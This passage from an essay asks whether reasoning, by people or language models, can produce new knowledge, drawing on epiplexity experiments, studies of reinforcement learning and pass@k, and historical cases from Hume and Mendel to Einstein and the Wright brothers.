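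Finzi and colleagues argue that the information came from the computing. An observer with unlimited time would not need AlphaZero's network, because a short program can find perfect moves by playing out every possible game to the end. No real player can do that, so for them having the rules of chess is very different from having the results of thousands of hours of self-play on specialised chips. This argument is an interpretation, because Finzi and colleagues did not measure AlphaZero's epiplexity, though they did run experiments on simpler systems.

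One of these used elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a rule sets each cell's new value based on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of values, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The researchers ran a rule for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained networks of the kind used in language models to predict the final row from the starting row. They estimated the information in 100 million tokens of these final rows.

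| Rule | When a cell becomes 1 | What happened in training | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Its left neighbour is 0 | Loss quickly reached its minimum | low | low |
| 30 | Either its left neighbour is 1, or at least one of the cell and its right neighbour is 1, but not both | Loss made no progress | low | high |
| 54 | Either the cell is 1, or at least one neighbour is 1, but not both | Loss fell slowly and kept falling | high | medium |

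Rule 15 moves the pattern along the row and flips it at each step, so there is little to learn. Rule 30 scrambles the row so thoroughly that the networks found nothing in it to learn. Rule 54 produces small patterns that travel and collide, and a network can learn how they behave. The three programs are almost the same length and did the same amount of computation. Computing can therefore create a great deal of learnable structure or none, depending on what it computes. Finzi and colleagues advise people who generate training data to avoid procedures that are quick and simple to reverse. Avoiding those procedures isn't enough, because Rule 30 is hard to reverse and produced only noise.

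The structure in rule 54 also depends on how much computing the learner has. In a follow-up with 64 steps, some networks predicted the final row directly, while others wrote out intermediate rows first. With enough computing, the networks that wrote out intermediate rows suddenly did better, and the measured epiplexity dropped. They had probably learned the rule itself and could apply it repeatedly, so they no longer needed to know about travelling patterns.

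Another experiment tested reasoning backwards. A murder mystery's author can choose the murderer and then plant clues, while the reader must infer the murderer from those clues. To imitate this, the researchers ran rule 30 for four steps on random rows of 32 cells and deleted the first *h* cells of the starting row, with *h* between zero and five. A network received the remaining cells and predicted the final row one cell at a time, receiving each true value before predicting the next.

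With *h* cells missing, there are 2ʰ possible starting rows. The networks' total loss settled at *h* bits, the lowest any predictor could reach, because the visible cells carry no information about the missing ones. The computing needed to reach that loss grew exponentially with *h*, which fits a strategy of running all 2ʰ candidates forward and eliminating those that conflict with the cells revealed so far. Epiplexity also rose with *h*, although the program that made the data has no step for working backwards. So the networks learned a procedure that was absent from that program, but they still couldn't predict the missing cells before any evidence about them appeared.

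### Structure, truth and usefulness

Data can have high epiplexity and still be false. A bank can train a risk model on financial crises generated by a simulator. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) explains that this can work, even though the simulator is just a program, because the risk model is given only the simulated prices and has to learn their patterns. The paper adds that the epiplexity of the prices could collapse if the risk model also had the simulator's code. But a simulator based on a mistaken theory of crises also produces patterns, and the risk model would learn those just as readily. Grosso and colleagues give the same warning about physics, where training on the output of a wrong model amplifies its errors.

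High epiplexity doesn't guarantee that data will be useful for a particular task either. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games written in two ways, with the final position either after the moves or before them. Putting the position first made the moves harder to predict and raised epiplexity. After further training, the networks that had seen the position first were clearly better at judging which side was ahead, but only about as good as the others at chess puzzles.

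Epiplexity also has practical limits. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) describes it as a static quantity that measures how much structure is available, but not what it takes to learn that structure. According to *Compositional Objectives* (2026), existing ways of estimating epiplexity are also too cumbersome to use directly as a training signal.

### Evidence and usable information

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, states premise 1 in a very general form. He treats reasoning as operations that a reasoner applies repeatedly to what it knows until they produce nothing new. He proves that, with unlimited computation, the final set of knowledge carries exactly as much information as the initial one, so reasoning only reveals information that was already there.

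The proof assumes that two bodies of knowledge carry equal information if the same things follow from them. A body of knowledge and the full set of its consequences always meet that condition, so the conclusion nearly restates the assumption and gives no independent support to premise 1. Karpowicz also says that the result is different with a finite budget, where reasoning can increase accessible information. In his toy example, it rises from three bits to five, and he is willing to call such an increase creativity.

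The apparent conflict between Karpowicz's theorem and AlphaZero comes from confusing new evidence with newly usable information. By the data processing inequality, no reasoner can use computing to gain evidence about an unobserved part of the world beyond what existing observations already carry. But computing can turn information that a bounded reasoner can't use into information that it can, as AlphaZero and factoring show. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) defines separate quantities for the information an agent's internal state shares with the hidden structure of its environment and for the structure that an observer with limited computing can extract.

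Premise 1 therefore holds for evidence but not for usable information. Before Neptune was discovered, the recorded positions of Uranus, together with Newton's laws, already carried information about where Neptune was, but nobody could use it until Le Verrier and others had done months of calculation. No amount of calculation could have shown that Neptune was blue, because its colour had no effect on the path of Uranus.

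## What counts as recombining known facts

Premise 2, that reasoning can only recombine known facts, resembles an older claim about ideas. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), David Hume argued that the mind can only compound, transpose, augment or diminish the materials that experience supplies, even though imagination seems unbounded. When we think of a golden mountain, we join two ideas we already had, gold and a mountain. In his account, we form the idea of God by augmenting without limit the goodness and wisdom we find in our own minds.

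Hume challenged doubters to produce an idea that didn't come from experience, then gave an example himself. Suppose someone has seen every shade of blue except one. If we lay out the other shades from darkest to lightest, this person will notice a gap, and Hume thought they could imagine the missing shade. He considered the case too unusual to change his general rule. But filling a gap between neighbours is interpolation, and scientists do it often. Dmitri Mendeleev used a gap in his table of elements to predict the properties of gallium in 1871, four years before anyone found it.

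Having an idea is also different from knowing a fact. We can imagine a golden mountain without knowing whether one exists. Hume treated facts separately from ideas, and argued that reason without experience can't discover what causes what. In his example, even with perfect reasoning, Adam could not have inferred from the fluidity and transparency of water that it would drown him.

In *The Act of Creation* (1964), the writer Arthur Koestler applied the recombination view to discoveries. He held that a creative act "uncovers, selects, re-shuffles, combines, synthesizes already existing facts, ideas, faculties, skills" rather than making something from nothing. He called the important cases *bisociation*, which connects previously independent frames of thought, whereas ordinary association stays within one frame (quoted in The Marginalian, 2013).

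One of Koestler's examples is Gutenberg, who wanted to print the Bible but could not carve 1,300 pages in wood. Coins and seals gave him the idea of casting letters in metal. But printers made an impression by rubbing the back of the paper, which was too weak for metal type. Then he watched a wine press at the grape harvest and realised it could supply the steady pressure he needed. Koestler also cites Newton's theory of gravity, which brought together familiar facts about tides, the moon and falling apples. That example is less convincing, because the theory also gives the exact rate at which gravity weakens with distance, which nobody can learn by comparing tides and apples.

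### Parts and operations

Koestler's description fits almost any discovery, because he doesn't specify what counts as a part or how parts may be combined. Every English book recombines letters, spaces and punctuation marks, and every proof recombines axioms using rules of inference. The 26 letters and a space can form about 10¹⁴³ strings of 100 characters, and a sentence can be one of them whether or not its content is new.

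*Good Bings copy, great Bings steal*, an online essay, applies this point to language models. Every text a model can read or produce is a string of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and a model is a mapping from such strings to next tokens. The number of possible mappings is enormous but finite. One of them continues "Here is a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis:" with a correct proof, although nobody had one when the essay appeared. Nearly all the others produce garbage. The difficulty is finding a good mapping, and knowing that they all recombine tokens doesn't help.

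Wiedermann and van Leeuwen's *Towards a Computational Theory of Epistemic Creativity* defines knowledge generation in a way that specifies both the parts and the operations. A process generates knowledge κ from an input ω within a theory *T* if κ is provable in *T* from ω and there is an explanation of why the process produces κ. *T* consists of a domain of knowledge and a set of inference rules. The definition is exact for arithmetic, but the paper also applies it to everyday thought, where the domain is in principle all human knowledge and the rules are those of "rational thinking". If we allow operations that broad, premise 2 means only that reasoners are limited to what they can reach by reasoning.

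Recombination may fail to solve a problem with a narrow set of operations but succeed when one more is allowed. A compass and an unmarked ruler are enough to divide any angle into two equal parts, but Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that no sequence of steps with these tools can divide every angle into three equal parts. Archimedes had found a way to do this centuries earlier with a marked ruler.

### Boden's three kinds of creativity

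In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, as when someone imagines a golden mountain. Exploratory creativity searches the possibilities that existing rules allow, as when a chess player finds a strong move that nobody has tried. Transformational creativity changes the rules themselves, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before.

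One of her examples of transformation is an idea of the chemist August Kekulé. As Koestler tells the story, Kekulé dozed off in 1865 and dreamt of a snake seizing its own tail, which led him to propose that the molecules of some organic compounds are closed rings. Chemists had assumed that such molecules were open chains, and they could not have found a ring by searching only among open chains.

Premise 2 allows combinational creativity, and it also allows exploration if we count the rules of the space as permitted operations. Transformation uses operations too, such as joining the two ends of a chain, dropping a rule, or replacing a rule with its opposite, even though the premise seems to exclude it. For example, nineteenth-century mathematicians developed non-Euclidean geometry by replacing Euclid's axiom about parallel lines with a contrary one.

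If premise 2 allows reasoners to change rules, it covers Kekulé's rings and non-Euclidean geometry but no longer rules out much. If it doesn't, it is false of people, and its defender needs a separate argument that machines can't do what Kekulé did. Some transformations also seem to need concepts that nobody has yet, which raises the separate problem of where those concepts come from.

### More combinations than anyone can test

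Researchers can go on combining familiar ideas for a very long time. In "Recombinant Growth" (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman modelled technological progress as crossing existing ideas, much as plant breeders cross varieties. For example, crossing the candle with electricity produced the electric light.

With *n* ideas there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 ideas make 4,950 pairs. They also make 161,700 triples and about 10³⁰ combinations of any size. Suppose one pair in a hundred produces a useful new idea, which can then be combined with all the others. The first round adds about 50 ideas, which brings the total to 150 and creates 6,225 untried pairs. After four rounds there are more than 600 ideas, and the fifth round adds about 1,400 more.

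Real economies don't grow like this, because somebody has to develop each combination. In Weitzman's model, the chance of turning a pair into something usable depends on how much people spend on it. Eventually there are far more promising pairs than anyone can afford to develop, and growth then depends on the share of its income a society spends on them. Weitzman concluded that the ultimate limit on growth may be our ability to process new ideas rather than to generate them. A laboratory that could assess 50 combinations a week would need about two years for the pairs in the example and 62 years for the triples. If people develop the best combinations first and the rest cost more and more to develop, growth could still slow down.

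Even if reasoning could only recombine known facts, it would take a long time to run out of combinations. The medical database PubMed lists more than 35 million papers, which make about 600 trillion pairs. Nearly all of these are worthless, so a reasoner that could pick out the few worth investigating would be extremely useful.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, found one such pair in 1986. In people with Raynaud's syndrome, cold or stress narrows the small arteries in the fingers and toes so sharply that the skin turns white and numb. Researchers studying the syndrome had found that patients' blood was often unusually thick and that their platelets, the cells that form clots, stuck together too easily. A separate group of researchers had found that eating fish oil makes blood thinner and platelets less sticky, and affects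 how blood vessels react.

Swanson noticed that fish oil changed the same things that seemed to be wrong in Raynaud's patients, and suggested that it might help them. Fish oil researchers and Raynaud's researchers hardly ever cited each other, and he found no paper that made the connection. He had no medical training and did no experiments, so all his evidence came from published papers. He called this "undiscovered public knowledge", since anyone could have read both sets of papers but nobody had put them together.

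In 1989, Ralph DiGiacomo and colleagues published a trial in which 32 patients with Raynaud's syndrome took capsules of either fish oil or olive oil for 12 weeks without knowing which. The researchers tested whether exposure to cold would bring on an attack. Before treatment, it did so in 11 fish oil patients with primary Raynaud's, the form with no known underlying disease. After six or twelve weeks, cold no longer triggered attacks in five of them, compared with one of nine in the olive oil group. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease did not benefit.

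By recombining known facts, Swanson reached a hypothesis that was new to everyone and worth testing, but the facts didn't prove it. In the earlier example, the forecaster, groundskeeper and referee could deduce that the match was off by pooling what they knew. Swanson's premises could all have been true even if fish oil did nothing for cold fingers, because the dose might have been too small or some other problem might have mattered more. It took a trial to find out that fish oil helped some patients and not others, and even that trial was small.

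### What reinforcement learning adds to a language model

Researchers can test a version of premise 2 with language models. The stock is whatever the base model (the model after pretraining) can already produce. They then train the model by reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers and see whether it can solve problems that it couldn't solve before. But a model chooses its tokens partly at random, so the base model might fail at a problem 99 times and solve it on the hundredth attempt.

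The usual measure is *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt at a problem independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. A problem that the model solves 1% of the time therefore has a 92% chance of being solved within 256 attempts. To estimate pass@k for a problem, researchers generate *n* answers, where *n* is at least *k*, and count the correct ones, *c*. They then calculate the chance that *k* answers drawn at random from the *n* include a correct one:

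pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. With 2 correct answers out of 10, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. For one model with 7 billion parameters, training raised the share of mathematics problems solved in one attempt from 10.2% to 28.3%, but lowered the share solved at least once in 256 attempts from 69.1% to 63.9%. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a hard American high-school mathematics competition, the base model eventually solved 23, including all 19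 that the trained version solved.

A model can guess a correct answer, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind answers to the hardest problems. They found that the base model had given valid solutions to most of the hard problems it answered correctly. They concluded that training had made the model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but had also made it lose some of the rare ones.

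In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain why a model may learn nothing from the hardest problems. In a common training method, the model makes a group of attempts at a problem, and each attempt scores 1 if correct and 0 if not. The training program then reinforces each attempt according to its *advantage*, which is its score minus the group's average, divided by the spread of the scores plus a tiny constant. If every attempt fails, every score equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the scores don't change the model.

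To get around this, Cai and colleagues found problems at or just beyond the limit of what a model could solve in 256 attempts. They trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions to a few of these, then continued with reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. But the worked solutions came from outside the model, so they gave it new material to recombine. Yue and colleagues also found that a model could solve more problems after training on a stronger model's answers.

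### Learning to combine skills

Researchers can't easily tell what a model has seen in pretraining, so Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, invented functions that transform strings of characters. A model first learned the functions one at a time. It was then trained with reinforcement learning on problems that apply one function to the output of another, and it learned to handle combinations it had never seen, including chains of more than two functions. The skill also carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic steps. Training the model to predict the next token on the same data produced neither result. When more attempts were allowed, the lead of the model trained with reinforcement learning shrank on easy problems but grew on hard ones.

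Other experiments support parts of this result. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained on two-part problems reached 69% accuracy on three-part problems, compared with 40% when trained on the original single problems. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a number puzzle in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Their models learned to solve larger puzzles and build kinds of expression absent from training, though some kinds stayed difficult.

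*Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning extended a model's ability to chain steps together if the model had already seen examples of two-part problems. Otherwise, the training produced no improvement, even though the model knew the separate steps. Yuan and colleagues might have got a different result because a general-purpose model has probably seen many nested operations during pretraining.

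*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematics test based on Boden's three kinds of creativity. For exploration, a model practised counting rectangles in an octagon and then had to count them in a twelve-sided figure. For combination, it had to use two separately learned skills in one problem. For transformation, the method from training became impractical, and the model needed a different one, such as counting too many cases and then subtracting the excess. Reinforcement learning helped noticeably with exploration, only a little with combination and hardly at all with transformation. But switching to another known method is a much smaller change than inventing a new geometry, so the test covers only a modest form of transformation.

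### Reliable steps and well-placed choices

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, argue that a model can gain an ability just by becoming more reliable at each step. If a problem takes five steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If training raises its success rate per step to 70%, that probability rises to 0.7⁵, or about 17%. This assumes that errors in different steps are independent.

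*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) describes models that were trained only on single operations in four artificial systems of algebra, then tested on problems with two to five operations. Of the problems that the base models had failed in all 128 attempts, the trained models solved 22.6% at least one time in eight, and on average they solved these 60% of the time. Some models also got worse at single operations they had already mastered. The paper cautions that practising single skills may not be enough for tasks that combine them, while practice on combined tasks also improves the single skills.

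Wang and colleagues count the newly solvable problems as new abilities, while Yue and colleagues would call a problem solvable if the base model solved it even once in many attempts. Both descriptions can fit the same model. A base model with a 0.24% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 27% chance of solving it within 128 attempts and 92% within 1,024. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that, given astronomically many attempts, even random tokens would form a correct solution. Whether training created an ability therefore depends partly on how many attempts we allow the base model.

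Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the places in a solution where reinforcement learning makes a difference. Training had raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers ran the base and trained models side by side and compared the token each ranked highest at every step. They used the trained model's token where the two differed and the base model's everywhere else. Only about 4% of the tokens came from the trained model, but accuracy reached 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training.

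The gain came from making specific choices at specific points. Making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, produced 35% of it. The trained model also often wrote "Wait" before checking its reasoning, but forcing the base model to write "Wait" at fixed points reduced accuracy to 4.5%. A sampling method that made the base model's likely outputs even likelier brought no consistent gain on these problems.

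A typical solution ran to about 6,200 tokens, so four per cent amounted to roughly 250 borrowed tokens, each of which could change everything that followed. With 256 attempts per problem, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model, though its lead over the base model could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues point out that their results don't establish that training creates solutions the base model could never produce. But the results do suggest that a model can contain most of what a solution needs and still fail because it makes a few bad choices, much as Weitzman's economy can have plenty of ideas and too little capacity to develop them.

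### From small models to frontier systems

Most of these experiments used models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and problems with short answers that a program can check. They are useful for finding mechanisms, some of which should also apply to larger models. For example, when every attempt in a group fails, the same training method has nothing to reinforce, whatever the model's size, and small improvements in reliability still add up over many steps.

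The experiments cannot establish how far reinforcement learning can take the strongest systems. Yue and colleagues leave open whether more training would eventually take a model beyond its base version. They also suggest letting models act over many turns and learn from the results, which they did not test. AlphaZero found strong chess moves without learning from human games. Yue and colleagues point out that language offers vastly more options than a board game, so training has to start from a pretrained model, and answers far from that model's typical output are usually nonsense.

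Long problems also make comparisons with the base model less informative. If a proof takes 100 steps, raising the success rate per step from 90% to 99% changes the chance of completing it from about 1 in 38,000 to more than 1 in 3. At 50% per step, the chance would be about 1 in 10³⁰. Such a proof would be within the model's reach only in the sense that any book is within reach of someone who knows the alphabet. The AI model that disproved the Jacobian Conjecture may have used only steps that mathematicians already knew, but no mathematician had found the right combination.

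## Where new concepts and hypotheses come from

From 1856 to 1863, Gregor Mendel bred peas in a monastery garden in Brno. When he crossed plants from round seeds with plants from wrinkled ones, all the new seeds were round. He grew those seeds, let the plants fertilise themselves, and counted 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones in the next generation, a ratio of about three to one. Mendel supposed that each plant carries two hidden factors for seed shape and passes on one of them at random, and that a single "round" factor is enough to make a seed round. A seed is then wrinkled only if both factors it inherits are "wrinkled", which happens in this generation with probability ½ × ½ = ¼.

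Mendel explained his counts of pea seeds by proposing inherited factors, which nobody had seen. Averaging or interpolating the counts would not have produced the idea of a factor. A hypothesis like this, which uses a concept absent from the data, is the best candidate for reasoning that goes beyond recombining known facts.

The ideas in Mendel's hypothesis were all familiar, though. People already knew about pairs, inheritance and chance, and Mendel had studied physics and mathematics in Vienna. Scientists often introduce a new concept this way, defining it as whatever does a certain job and describing the job in existing terms. So Mendel recombined ideas, but he did not just recombine known facts, because the existence of the factors was not a known fact and didn't follow from any. A defender of premise 2 can reply that a guess isn't yet knowledge, and Mendel did make further crosses to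 test his guess.

### Abduction and conjecture

Peirce called abduction "the only logical operation which introduces any new idea". But his pattern for it doesn't explain where the idea comes from, because someone must already have thought of a hypothesis before anyone can notice that it would explain a surprising fact. Peirce saw this and explained the origin of hypotheses separately. He argued that trillions of hypotheses could be proposed for any phenomenon, yet physicists usually get close to the right one within a dozen guesses. He inferred that evolution has given people an instinct for guessing how nature works.

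It is hard to believe that this instinct works in modern physics, because finding food and throwing stones would hardly have prepared our ancestors to understand curved spacetime. De Waal (2016), in *Charles Sanders Peirce and the Abduction of Einstein*, points out that common sense gives little or no guidance in modern physics and can even mislead us.

Karl Popper thought that logic could not explain how people come up with theories. He once began a lecture in Vienna by telling physics students to take pencil and paper, observe carefully and write down what they observed. They asked what he wanted them to observe. In his account, scientists start with a problem, conjecture a solution, deduce predictions from it and try to refute them. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, which no number of white swans can prove. On this view, a conjecture that survives its tests is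 as good as any other, even if it came from a dream or a random number generator.

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), David Deutsch argues that people guess explanations rather than derive them from observation. The stars look like cold dots, but we explain them as enormous hot spheres powered by nuclear fusion, though nobody has seen inside one. For Deutsch, a good explanation is hard to vary. The Greeks explained winter by the goddess Persephone's yearly return to the underworld, but a different goddess with a different story would have explained it equally well. The explanation based on the tilt of the Earth's axis is harder to vary because it also has to account for Australia having summer in December.

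In his 2012 essay *Creative Blocks*, Deutsch objected to the idea that a machine could gain knowledge by extrapolating from experience. He had seen thousands of dates, all in years beginning with 19, but he was not surprised when years started beginning with 20, because his expectation came from knowing how calendars work, not from the pattern.

Yet Deutsch says people make guesses by rearranging, combining, altering and adding to ideas they already have. He disputes the claim that observations determine the explanation, so he could accept a version of premise 2 that is about ideas while rejecting premise 1.

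### A list of every hypothesis

Bayesians have a less mysterious account. A reasoner starts with a set of hypotheses, gives each a probability, and revises these as evidence arrives. If *H* is a hypothesis and *E* the evidence, Bayes' theorem gives the revised probability:

P(*H* | *E*) = P(*E* | *H*) × P(*H*) / P(*E*).

Suppose you buy a coin in a joke shop and think it 99% likely to be ordinary and 1% likely to have two heads. You toss it ten times and get ten heads. An ordinary coin does this one time in 1,024 and a two-headed coin always does, so the probability of two heads rises from 1% to about 91%. On this view, a startling new hypothesis was already on the list of possibilities, but had a low probability until the evidence raised it.

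Now suppose that the ten tosses alternate perfectly between heads and tails. This rules out the two-headed coin. An ordinary coin produces this sequence one time in 1,024, as it does any other sequence of ten, and since no other hypothesis remains, the theorem implies that the coin is certainly ordinary. Most people would suspect a trick. But "the tosser is controlling how it lands" was not on the list, and evidence can't raise the probability of a hypothesis that starts at zero. Adding "something else" to the list doesn't help much, because applying the theorem then requires the probability of alternating tosses given "something else", which nobody can calculate without specifying what it is.

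In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a list of every computer program that makes predictions, in which each extra bit of length halves a program's starting probability. The list includes programs that calculate the predictions of general relativity, and it would have included them in Newton's day. But the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length, and no algorithm can do Solomonoff's calculation exactly because, as with searches for proofs, there is no general way to tell which programs will run forever.

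A complete list of hypotheses exists in principle, but no bounded reasoner can go through it. Kyle Stanford argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of the theories that later replaced their own. A physicist in 1850 could not have given general relativity even a low probability, because nobody had stated it. Bayes' theorem is a good way to weigh hypotheses once someone has them, but real reasoners still have to generate a few promising ones. Peirce attributed this ability to instinct, and AI developers now try to produce it by training.

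### Galileo's falling stones

Some philosophers think that thought experiments give us more than hypotheses. Galileo's best-known example, from *Two New Sciences* (1638), concerns Aristotle's doctrine that heavier bodies fall faster. It goes like this:

1. Suppose that a large stone falls with a speed of eight and a small one with a speed of four.
2. Tie them together. The small stone should hold back the large one, and the large one should hurry the small one along, so the pair should fall at a speed below eight.
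3. But the pair is heavier than the large stone alone, so by Aristotle's doctrine it should fall at a speed above eight.
4. Both can't be true, so the doctrine is wrong, and Galileo concluded that the stones fall at the same speed.

James Robert Brown argued in *The Laboratory of the Mind* (1991) that Galileo's thought experiment gives us knowledge of nature without new data. Galileo moved from Aristotle's theory to his own without making any observations. The new theory isn't a truth of logic, and Brown didn't think it followed from old data. He concluded that in a few cases like this one, people grasp a law of nature directly through a kind of intellectual perception, much as some philosophers think mathematicians perceive facts about numbers. If he is right, premise 1 is false.

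John Norton replied that thought experiments are arguments with picturesque details. In his view, whatever they show us about the world follows from their premises, which we learned from experience or merely assumed.

Galileo's case can be written as such an argument. Assume that a body's speed of fall, *v*(*w*), depends only on its weight *w*. Assume also that a joined pair never falls faster than its faster part or slower than its slower part. Two stones of weight *w* fall at the same speed, so joining them gives *v*(2*w*) = *v*(*w*). Adding a third stone gives a speed between *v*(2*w*) and *v*(*w*), which are equal, so *v*(3*w*) = *v*(*w*). Repeating this step gives *v*(*nw*) = *v*(*w*) for any number *n* of stones. Any two weights that are whole multiples of the same unit therefore fall at the same speed.

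Both assumptions can fail. A small raindrop falls at about two metres per second and a large one at about nine, and when two equal drops merge, the new drop falls faster than either did. Heavier things can fall faster without contradiction, and in air they often do. The other assumption rules out, without argument, that iron and wood of the same weight might fall differently. In 1986 Ephraim Fischbach and colleagues suggested from old measurements that a weak, unknown force might make different materials fall differently. Physicists had to build sensitive experiments to look for this force, and they did not find it.

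Brown grants that intellectual perception can err, as eyesight can. But the raindrop example shows exactly where the reasoning depends on facts about the world, so it supports Norton. Norton's view still credits Galileo with a real achievement. Aristotle's readers could have imagined tying two stones together centuries earlier, but, as with proofs, knowing the premises was not enough to know which step to take.

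### Einstein's leap

Einstein held that no logical argument leads from experience to the basic laws of physics, and he thought that scientists reach them by an intuitive leap. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) explains a diagram of scientific discovery that he drew in 1952 for his friend Maurice Solovine. Experience lies at the bottom, and the leap goes up from there to axioms. Scientists then deduce particular statements from the axioms and test them against experience.

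*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) argues that language models can't make the leap to new axioms, using general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as its example. Einstein couldn't have deduced the theory's axioms, because they were the starting points for deduction. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doesn't think induction could have produced them either, because the data gave so little sign that Newton was wrong. The one known anomaly was in Mercury's orbit, and astronomers attributed it to an unseen planet proposed by Le Verrier. A system trained to reduce its prediction errors would therefore have had almost no errors to correct.

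Einstein used a thought experiment. In 1907 he realized that a man falling off a roof would feel no gravity. He also imagined a physicist in a closed box accelerating through empty space. When the physicist lets go of some objects, the floor accelerates up to meet them, so they all seem to fall at the same rate, as they would on Earth without air. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable within a small enough region. He called this the equivalence principle.

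Zahavy believes that Einstein reached this idea by simulating what a body would feel, and calls language models "structurally incapable" of doing the same. He proposes connecting them to world models, which are AI simulations of an environment in which the system can act, for example by cutting a lift's cable. He accepts that a language model could plausibly have done the later work on the equations. In 1913 Einstein and Marcel Grossmann considered nearly correct equations but discarded them because they wrongly thought the equations failed to reproduce Newton's law for weak gravity. Zahavy thinks current systems could in theory catch a mistake like that.

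Zahavy is right that no failed prediction forced physicists to develop general relativity, but they had another reason to want a new theory of gravity. Newton's gravity acts instantly across any distance, whereas under special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905, no influence can travel faster than light. Zahavy thinks an AI could find conflicts of this kind.

Physicists also had a very precise fact that Newton's theory left unexplained. In that theory a body's inertial mass, *m*ᵢ, measures how hard it is to accelerate, and its gravitational mass, *m*g, measures how strongly gravity pulls it. A falling body obeys

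*m*ᵢ*a* = *m*g*g*, so *a* = (*m*g/*m*ᵢ)*g*.

Loránd Eötvös had shown that inertial and gravitational mass are equal to about one part in a billion, so everything falls with the same acceleration. If a falling man lets go of his keys, their acceleration relative to him is *g* − *g* = 0, and they float beside him. We can work this out without imagining what falling feels like, and Newton derived a general version of it in the *Principia*.

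Einstein extended the principle from falling bodies to everything else, including light. Nothing known in 1907 implied this extension, and it was not enough by itself. In 1911 he used the principle to predict that the sun would bend passing starlight by 0.83 arcseconds. The finished theory of 1915 gave about twice that, and observations of the 1919 eclipse favoured the larger figure. The extension was a leap, but Einstein could state it in a sentence, and it is hard to see why only someone with a body could propose it.

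Several other replies reach similar conclusions. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) accepts that bodily experience may be enough for abduction but doubts that it is always necessary. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, think that an intelligent system's states must connect to some environment, but that this environment can be digital. *LLMs can't jump* treats the leap as a single universal ability that takes different forms in physics and mathematics. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) finds no support for this in what mathematicians do.

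Einstein's memories are also uncertain evidence about how he worked. As a boy he imagined chasing a beam of light, and he later traced special relativity to that picture. *Einstein World Models* (2026) notes that he rejected the frozen wave he would have seen because it conflicted with experience and with Maxwell's equations for electromagnetism, which again fits Norton's view. *Gibbs and Einstein in 1902* (2026) points out that his 1940 account of the theory's origins left out Henri Poincaré and the most relevant work of Hendrik Lorentz. These omissions make the discovery look more like a solitary leap.

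AI systems can already make smaller leaps. *The Socratic PAUSE* mentions hypotheses from Google's AI system Co-Scientist. Researchers later confirmed some of the system's predictions in the laboratory. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) tested whether models would give up their usual answer to a problem when the stated constraints excluded it, and several found the one correct alternative. But the researchers in that test supplied the constraints, whereas Einstein had to decide for himself which constraints a theory of gravity should meet.

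### Powered flight

In *Theory Is All You Need* (2024), Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg argue that AI predicts from past data, while people can form a theory that the data seem to contradict and then look for evidence. They suggest that a language model trained on everything written up to 1633 would have repeated the majority view, which Galileo disputed, that the sun moves round the Earth.

Felin and Holweg's main example is powered flight. Around 1900 eminent scientists doubted that heavy flying machines were practical, and earlier attempts had mostly failed. In October 1903 the *New York Times* guessed that success might take one million to ten million years. Orville and Wilbur Wright flew that December. Felin and Holweg credit the brothers' theory of flight, which split the task into lift, propulsion and steering and so gave them specific things to try.

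The Wright brothers did have some evidence that human flight was possible. Birds fly, and in the 1890s Otto Lilienthal made about 2,000 glider flights. Wilbur began in 1899 by asking the Smithsonian Institution for published work on flight. The brothers' theory also needed correcting. Their 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated, so they built a wind tunnel and measured well over a hundred small wings. They used their theory to decide what to measure, but they could not have worked out the right wing without measuring.

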